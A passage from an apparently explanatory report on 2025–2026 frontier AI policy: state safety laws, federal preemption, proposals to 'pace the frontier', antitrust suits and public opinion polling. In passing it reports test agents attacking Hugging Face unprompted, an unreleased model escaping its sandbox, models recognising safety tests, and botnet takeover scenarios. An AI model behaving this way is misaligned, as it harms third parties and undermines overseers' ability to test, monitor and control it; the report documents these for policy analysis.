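The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" must involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion of damage. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in doing so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers without hurting anybody, the break-in would probably not count unless the agent had also deceived its developer. SB 1047 would have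 covered more, because it counted any action that a model took without being asked and that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

### New York and Illinois follow California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was finished. That version banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to model it more closely on California's law. The rewritten act drops the ban and caps fines at $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences. It keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gives oversight to an office in the state's financial regulator.

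Illinois copied the same approach but restored one of the duties that California had dropped. SB 315 passed "nearly unanimously" in May 2026, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Large developers must publish a safety framework. They must also report critical incidents within 72 hours and send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state's emergency agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP (2026). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

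Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a yearly check on whether the developer complies with the act. An auditor could therefore approve a company that follows a weak framework. Still, a developer usually sells the same model in every state, so Californians would learn something about the model they use from an Illinois audit.

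Lawyers disagree about how to describe the three laws. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork" of state rules, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them essentially a national framework. The second description fits better for now because, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, the laws' definitions, thresholds and structure are nearly the same. A company that meets the strictest version of each duty will mostly comply with all three. The laws could still diverge as each state amends its own.

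### Why Anthropic wanted disclosure first

Anthropic backed all three state laws, and Amodei explained the strategy in June 2026, shortly before the Illinois signing. He presents it as an answer to what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to control early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, but difficult to control by the time they are clear. He saw disclosure as a way around this because it would show legislators what to target before they wrote detailed rules. He admits that measures like these "felt like all that was possible" at the time.

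By June he thought the first half of the plan had served its purpose. Mythos had shown that a frontier model could threaten banks and critical infrastructure, and he expected biological risks to follow soon. The public can learn about such a model through disclosure, but disclosure gives nobody the power to keep it off the market, so Anthropic's June proposal went further. He also worried that the measures politicians were considering were at least a year behind AI.

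The argument is reasonable, though it gives the disclosure laws slightly too much credit. The warning that changed minds in Washington came from a company that had published safety reports for years without any law requiring it. SB 53 will matter more when a company wants to keep such a discovery secret. The plan also depended on legislators moving quickly to the second stage. The disclosure laws contain few provisions for what should happen next, and the states that passed them gave no regulator the power to act on a worrying report.

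### The dispute over federal preemption

Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which American lawyers call preemption. The technology industry's main argument for it is that developers should not have to follow fifty sets of rules for a product they sell nationwide. Some of the developers' critics would also accept a single national law if it were strong enough. Anthropic told California's legislators that it would prefer federal rules, but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Opponents object to removing state laws before Congress has replaced them.

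In May 2025, in the first serious attempt to block state AI laws, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That autumn, supporters failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up the task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, and threatened states that had them with the loss of some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. A court has to strike it down or Congress has to override it, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the December order, and Illinois passed its law despite the order and the request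 to Congress. At the Illinois signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president had been unwilling to act because many of them were "captive to special interests", Capitol News Illinois reported.

State legislators have also prepared for a federal law. Under section 5(e), SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts it, and section 22757.13 allows California to accept a federal incident report in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested in October 2025 that matching laws in California and New York might better withstand a challenge. Similar laws do make it harder to argue that companies face contradictory demands, but they would not protect against an act of Congress that expressly overrode them.

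In 2026 the dispute shifted from whether to have federal rules to what states should give up in return for them. Several drafts earlier in the year would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, but the three main proposals before Congress in early December would leave stronger state laws in place. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect on 1 January 2027.

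## Why did calls to slow down return in 2026, and what do they ask for?

No European Union or US state law limits how fast a company may improve its models. The Future of Life Institute asked for such a limit in 2023, but the leading companies carried on. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of those companies asked for the means to impose one. In September, the heads of several of the companies agreed that development should slow down. They call the slowdown "pacing the frontier" and insist that it is different from a pause.

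### AI systems that help to build their successors

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is when AI models help make better AI models, which then help make even better ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, treats it as a matter of degree. For years, companies have used models for routine tasks such as writing the code that filters training data. In the most extreme form, which he calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor and the successor would build the next, without any person intervening or understanding how. No model can do this yet, but he thinks one may be able to soon.

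The companies have already moved some way along this scale. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI could barely program four years earlier but was now writing most of the leading companies' code. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The worry is that each AI model will help build the next one faster. Suppose each model halves the time needed to build its successor. If the first step takes eight months, the next steps take four, two, one and so on, and every later generation arrives within 16 months of the start. Real progress would be messier, because experiments still need computing power and long training runs. But even three or four halvings would leave safety researchers very little time with each model.

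In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face and other companies. Nobody had asked them to, and the attacks were unrelated to their task. The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but they gave people who feared a loss of control a real example to cite.

### What the employees asked for

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and the letter's page now shows 1,171.

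The employees wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control them. They said society might need "the option to buy time". But each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. The employees therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

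News reports made the employees' request sound stronger than it was. A CNN story carried by ABC11, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), reported that they had urged the government to slow AI down, but they had asked only for the ability to do so. Like paying for alignment research, the request costs the companies almost nothing, and someone who hopes never to slow AI down can still support it.

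That helps explain who signed. The heads of the three leading developers had declined to sign the 2023 letter. This time Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Some signatories wanted more than the text requested. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

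The letter did not define pacing. A week later, in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or everywhere, reach a specified level of capability. They suggested that the United States might begin with rules for its own companies and extend them to other countries later. They answered the obvious objection, that China would catch up, by arguing that a slower American frontier would slow China too, because Chinese companies train on the answers of American models and steal American methods and models. This is true only of the progress that China borrows. A Chinese company with enough chips and good researchers could keep improving its models without American help.

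### From a warning to a plan

OpenAI had started to slow down before its competitors agreed to anything. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment used to test it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the pause. In early September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and publicly warned of the danger to humanity. On 11 September *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies.

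The next day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build itself. The second was that a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent that time on alignment.

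His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company takes them in, as Anthropic promised to do at once, so that somebody can check whether it is keeping its word.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
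3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that both sides comply.

Amodei expects the third step to be the hardest. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how he divides it into levels. Governments could most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They would find it harder to agree on testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for self-improvement. He compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. A limit on self-improvement would be harder to verify, however, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot observe the pace of research.

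Within hours, other technology executives endorsed Dario Amodei's call to slow down. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were among those who agreed the same day, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Of these four, only Musk had signed the 2023 letter.

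A social media post commits its author to little, and some of the endorsers had interests of their own. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Altman also expected to give up little. He wrote that progress would still be rapid, only "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety checks and monitoring take time and money.

### How pacing differs from the 2023 pause

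| | The 2023 letter | Pacing, as Amodei proposed it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | All the key developers, or governments if they refuse | Anthropic first, then companies in democracies with their governments' help, then rival states |
| What it limits | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and training or releasing models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities |
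| For how long | At least six months | 60 to 90 days for each significantly more capable model, longer if an agency decides so; no end date for the system as a whole |
| What ends it | Shared safety rules, with no provision for what happens if they are not ready | The wait runs out, or a blocked model gets the safeguards it lacked |
| How anyone verifies it | The signatories demanded verification but did not describe it | Embedded evaluators and compulsory tests inside companies; nothing settled between countries |

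A pause would have stopped every model above the threshold, including a safe one. Under pacing, a developer whose safety work keeps up can carry on, which gives it a reason to do that work quickly. But somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and models have learned to recognise the tests available for this.

Pacing also avoids part of Nora Belrose's objection to the 2023 letter, that a pause would deprive alignment researchers of new models and end in a sudden jump, because new models would keep arriving, only less often. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also distinguishes pacing from halting. He considers halting AI a blunder, because developers would later resume from a worse position, and compares pacing to "flattening the curve" in an epidemic. But he complains that nobody has worked out what pacing would mean in practice. Opponents can therefore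 accuse its supporters of wanting things they do not want, and supporters can promise benefits that no real mechanism would deliver. If nobody designs a good version in advance, he expects politicians to adopt a bad one after the next scare.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei answers part of that complaint in his second essay, published on 30 November. He proposes a law based on five principles. Parekh, who gives the details in two newsletter posts, says it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

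1. Risk assessment. A company would assess each frontier model when it begins training or using it internally, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and an unreleased model can misbehave. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. A government agency, or a private organisation that the government licenses, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run, but only through a defined procedure.
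3. Embedded evaluators. The law would require the access that Anthropic now grants voluntarily.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement. A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. Pacing the frontier. An agency would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability until their safety and security had caught up.

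Under the fifth principle, Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies may spend on research. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), he is open to both this limit and blocking models that lack safeguards, but he is more "enthusiastic" about blocking models because this rewards companies for making their technology safer.

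Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, argues that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. An agency could stop a training run because a model was too capable for its safeguards, without having to show that harm was imminent. Amodei's proposal had grown considerably in the five months since June, when he asked only for a power to block or reverse a model's release.

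Amodei also thinks that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, and that states should be able to pass stricter rules "in most areas" (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This seems to conflict with the draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in October, which would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic had promised to change that language by the time the essay appeared, and the essay may reflect the change, although "most" could still allow federal law to override stricter state rules in some areas. Amodei also writes that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), otherwise a frequent critic, strongly agrees with him on both points.

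### Fourteen days, ninety days and six weeks

Anthropic has adopted its own rule without waiting for Congress, though it is less strict than the one the company recommends. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. It may use the model for safety and security work immediately. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait.

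A wait of this kind limits how many times a year AI can improve itself in sequence, with each new model building the next. A 14-day wait allows up to 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows about four. Such a wait therefore rules out the runaway case in which new generations arrive hourly. It is unclear whether it would delay progress much before AI could otherwise improve that fast.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long warned about AI, thinks Amodei's plan would gain almost no time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He had earlier compared the plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading the second essay, he thought slowing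 to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

Even 84 days is an overestimate, because Häggström assumes that all progress stops during each wait. Anthropic's researchers would carry on with the previous model. If a new model would make them 25% faster, using the old one for two weeks would set them back less than three days. If the new model would double their speed, they would lose a week per wait, or six weeks over six waits.

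The same calculation suggests that the waits in the proposed law may be too short. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk, but they would delay progress by that much only if research stopped completely during each wait. If each new model would double the speed of research, the real delay would be six to nine months, so the agency would have to use its power to lengthen the waits.

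Häggström's deeper objection is moral. Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do, but he holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Supporters call this view SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Amodei answers that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that a company can do more to improve others' practices when it is in the lead. Mowshowitz replies that the leader also draws the others into the race. By Amodei's account, a company that is not in the lead can still set an example, though a less powerful one, so Anthropic could probably slow down more than it has and still influence other companies.

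Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the work was unfinished. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

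These steps took people away from other work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Investors did not seem to mind, and the shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading proves little, but it weakens the common claim that shareholders will punish a listed company for slowing down.

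### OpenAI's limit and the Sanders–Casar bill

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would agree on these limits and would need new safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Amodei's waiting period would instead restrict how quickly AI gets ahead of people. Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman give the government no role and propose no waiting period or means of enforcement. A company that disagreed about where the limit lay, or about whether a safeguard worked, could carry on.

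Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further than either company. Their bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist. A company that dislikes regulation now gains whenever Congress fails to act, but under this bill it would lose money every month until Congress finished the rules.

A pause of this kind would end as soon as rules existed, even bad ones, and companies desperate to resume would press for quick and lenient rules. Once the pause ended, only the ban on superintelligence would remain. Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". None of the three main proposals before Congress in early December includes a general pause.

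### The case against slowing down

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects that a slowdown would help China and that Anthropic's warnings are a bid for regulatory capture.

Amodei's own figures partly support the first. By his estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If a single 90-day wait halted progress entirely, it could use up between a quarter and a half of that lead, and several waits could use up the rest. In practice some progress would continue during a wait, so less of the lead would be lost, but the wait would also be less protective. Amodei would offset the loss with tighter controls on chip exports to China. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. This is plausible for one modest delay, but a long slowdown that China didn't join would depend heavily on those controls.

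One version of the capture charge came from the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who wrote in a post quoted by Berkowitz that Amodei was making the case for ending open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. Amodei's law would exempt companies well behind the frontier, so it would not burden a typical start-up. Developers of the best open models have more to fear, because a power to block releases could amount to a ban on open models. Critics made the same objection to licensing in 2023.

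Opponents of a slowdown have interests at stake too. Parekh lists Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as the main dissenter on the first day, and Nvidia sells chips that might go unsold in a slowdown. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also rejected a coordinated slowdown, and describes some technology leaders as bristling at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. The events of the summer had made that suggestion hard to dismiss.

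President Trump's opposition matters more than any executive's because the second and third steps of Amodei's plan need the federal government. Trump refuses to accept global control of AI, a position his administration stated at the New Delhi summit in February. Parekh writes that Washington called the September warnings a hoax. Still, the White House has agreed on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline is compatible with Trump's refusal because the two governments can warn each other about an accident without either accepting a limit.

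### Two lawsuits that pull in opposite directions

Companies that agree to slow down together also risk breaking American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If the big carmakers agreed to launch no new models for a year, buyers would get worse cars for their money, and a court would be unlikely to accept the carmakers' reasons. Even safety is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had argued its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy work.

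On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will have to prove that an agreement existed, since companies can usually react legally to each other's public statements. One chief executive published a plan for coordination and others publicly agreed the same day, which probably weakens the defence.

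Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Altman said that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an exemption or legislation. They may both be right, because they have different activities in mind. Companies can share a method for stopping agents from breaking out of a test without restricting anyone's products, but an agreement not to train larger models before a certain date would restrict them. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would clarify which conversations are legally safe without letting companies use AI safety as cover for agreements about prices or hiring.

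A statute would avoid most of the legal risk. If the law imposes the waiting period, the companies don't need to agree on one among themselves, and American law lets competitors lobby for a statute together. A company may also slow down by itself, as Anthropic did with its 14-day delay. The legally safest options are therefore a voluntary delay by one company and a compulsory delay for all of them. A voluntary delay by all of them, which many executives endorsed in September, is riskier.

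On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued for the opposite reason. According to Claims Journal, they asked a court in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing the most advanced models any further. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. To grant the request, a judge would have to decide which models count as the most advanced and what would make it safe to resume, decisions that legislators with expert staff have struggled to make for three years.

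The executives' statements are evidence against them in both cases. Plaintiffs who want development stopped can cite a chief executive's warnings of catastrophe, and those who want it to continue can cite a chief executive agreeing with a rival about slowing down. Company lawyers may conclude that executives should do neither, which would leave the public less informed.

### What is binding so far

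No European or American law on frontier models limits how fast companies may train them. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a particular model, and American states can punish a company that hides incidents or ignores its own safety plan. Amodei's five principles, the Sanders–Casar bill and the SAFE AI Act's proposed limits on how fast models gain abilities all await a vote.

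Every step companies have taken to slow down is voluntary, including OpenAI's pause in August, Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week delay, and the use of evaluators inside Anthropic. The White House Accord adds auditors but no limit on speed. Anthropic decides which of its models "advances the frontier" and so triggers the wait, and which research counts as improving capabilities. METR's team can see whether the company follows its rule but cannot enforce it.

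Anthropic could make the promise somewhat firmer by writing the wait into the safety framework that California requires it to publish. The state could then penalise a breach, though Anthropic could still drop the wait by revising the framework. In January the company will decide for itself whether its safety and security have improved enough to begin training the next model.

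## Which remedies does the public support, and do radical demands help or hurt moderate ones?

Companies and officials have made nearly all the decisions about these remedies, but pollsters have asked the public about them since 2023. Most Americans support almost any remedy, including a pause, when a pollster asks about it by itself. Far fewer choose a pause when strict safety rules are the alternative. People who favour a remedy also seldom do much to get it adopted.

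### Support for each remedy

In April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults. It estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it. Regulation like the FDA's control of medicines was more popular, with 70% in favour and 21% against. YouGov found more support for a pause, between 58% and 61% depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the difference.

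The fullest recent poll is the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which prints the exact wording of every question. The institute, an American think tank that favours regulation, questioned 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, a week after President Trump ordered a voluntary testing scheme and a month before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The consulting firm Bryson Gillette has asked about more drastic measures. The Future of Life Institute published the firm's first survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), in the same month as its own Statement on Superintelligence. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports a newer one. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) gives a figure for support for the Sanders–Casar bill.

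| Remedy | Source, respondents and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on AI research | Rethink Priorities: 2,444 US adults, April 2023 | 51% for, 25% against |
| Immediate pause until developers prove safety | Bryson Gillette: 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | Just under two-thirds for |
| Pause and ban on superintelligence (Sanders–Casar bill) | Common Dreams: US voters, September 2026 | 68% for |
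| No superintelligent AI built by companies | Mousicos: 1,000 registered US voters, September 2026 | 58% oppose companies building it |
| Regulation like the FDA's | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 70% for, 21% against |
| Formal review before release, like that for new drugs | AI Policy Institute: 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | 68%, against 20% for light-touch oversight |
| Compulsory government review before release | The same poll | 65%, against 22% for voluntary review |
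| A bill requiring safety tests before release | The same poll | 71% for, 13% against |

A drug-style review is close to a licence, though none of these questions mentions licences. Majorities of both parties support such a review, with 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans in favour. The AI Policy Institute did not ask about compute thresholds or research grants, which few voters are likely to have an opinion on.

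Majorities also favor regulation when asked about it in general terms. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March 2026 that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted as little as possible.

Opinion on the speed of AI has been stable, despite the summer's break-ins and the executives' calls for a slowdown. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put the share who held that view at 63%. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that it was 64% in a late September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The two surveys offered slightly different answer choices, which could hide a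 small shift, but a large one is unlikely.

### How wording changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters about much the same idea in three ways. First it asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 82% agreed. Then it offered a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on anything more powerful than today's systems until research proved such systems safe. The ban was chosen by 63% and no regulation by 17%. Finally it offered a choice between the ban and mandatory "guardrails", and 21% chose the ban while 66% chose the guardrails.

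The first question only asked voters whether they agreed with a reasonable-sounding sentence, which people tend to do. The second offered only a ban or no action. The third added a middle option and described it generously, as guardrails that would address extreme risks, including AI that evades human control. Developers do not know how to guarantee that guardrails would do this. A supporter of a pause could fairly complain that voters had to choose between a burdensome remedy and an easier one that the question assumed would work.

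The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that voters prefer mandatory standards to every alternative they were offered, but a slowdown was not one of the options. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down without stopping it, which is closer to pacing than to a pause.

Respondents to Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey read long descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and rated lists of benefits and risks, including human extinction. People who have just considered extinction may be readier to support a pause than people who answer without preparation. Some respondents also supported contradictory policies. Among those who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported heavily regulated development, so a few must have supported both. The 2026 question, by contrast, asked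 whether voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, and voters can oppose this without wanting a law against it.

Industry groups can also get poll results that help their case. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), a survey of 1,978 registered voters for a technology trade association, found that 75% wanted a single national policy on AI. But voters can want a national policy and still accept state laws. When the AI Policy Institute asked about the states directly, half of voters would let them regulate until Congress passes a law, another 20% would let them do so regardless, and only 16% would forbid it.

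Polling on competition with China shows the same effect. TechNet found that 69% of voters worried about other countries moving faster on AI. When Fox News made voters choose in December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara (2025), *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In the September 2026 poll, about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control a high priority, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

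### Agreement and salience

A politician also needs to know whether voters care enough about AI to change their vote. Political scientists call this salience, and AI has had little of it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) cite a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked the use of AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They also found that few people searched online for "AI extinction", even after the pause letter and the Bletchley summit, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news reports in August 2025 about suicides linked to chatbots.

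By 2026 AI had become a bigger political issue, mainly because of data centres. Seven in ten Americans opposed having one nearby, according to a Gallup poll in May, and more than 800 local groups were organising against them. One small-town petition in Pennsylvania collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a project, while PauseAI's largest protest drew about 300 people. These figures aren't directly comparable, because signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a march, but residents also had a particular building to oppose and a local council that could refuse it.

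It isn't clear that this anger helps any remedy for catastrophic risk. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% of voters would rather keep new data centres out of their community than allow them without AI rules. When it offered data centres with safety rules and help for displaced workers, only 38% still wanted to keep them out, and 47% accepted them. Some opponents might therefore drop their objection in return for regulation, though most people who live beside a noisy data centre would presumably still want the noise to stop.

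Voters who care about AI also lack an obvious party to vote for. Labow reports that 23% trust the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. In Britain, Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* found that 85% want stronger laws to make AI safe. It also found that people who favour regulation are more likely to vote than those who do not, though they may base their vote on other issues.

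### Which harms move people to act

Two experiments have tested which harms from AI make people want to act. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for a campaign agency and two non-profit organisations, showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three about each of six kinds of harm. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling. This method forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they might give every message a high score.

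Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about existential risk ranked last overall, though fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. These rankings are relative, so a message that ranked low can still persuade people. Choosing a message also doesn't commit people to anything. In focus groups, people worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

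Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 it reported a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the lab then measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

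The index ranks the harms against each other, so a score of 14 does not mean that extinction motivated 14% of readers. In both experiments, extinction motivated people least. Jobs came first in the American test, which had no environmental messages, but well behind the environment in the other. The studies also covered different countries and used different measures.

Both experiments tested what sociologists call diagnostic frames, or ways of describing a problem. A campaigner can use the results to choose which harm to mention first, but not to predict which remedy people will support. A parent alarmed by chatbots may want age limits, which would not stop a company from training a more dangerous model. Averages can also mislead a small campaign. Extinction may still be the right subject for PauseAI if it doesn't move most people but turns one in a thousand into a committed volunteer.

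In experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. This weakens the complaint that campaigners who emphasize extinction distract the public from other worries, although they may still distract legislators, who have less time.

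*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in the summer of 2026. The research firm Engagious played messages to conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. In the first round, in July, participants supported six specific measures, including federal testing, incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives preferred these measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy.

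Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei persuaded liberals in that round but not conservatives. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard of, and they found catastrophic risk much more plausible. This result is promising but tentative, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds and focus groups do not represent the whole population. It suggests that the earlier experiments, which took place before the attack, may understate how well a message about loss of control would work now.

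### The radical flank effect

A movement's radicals may change how people see its moderates. The sociologist Herbert Haines called this the radical flank effect in 1984, in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights*. The effect is positive if the radicals make moderates look reasonable, or frighten people in power into dealing with the moderates. It is negative if the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals say or do.

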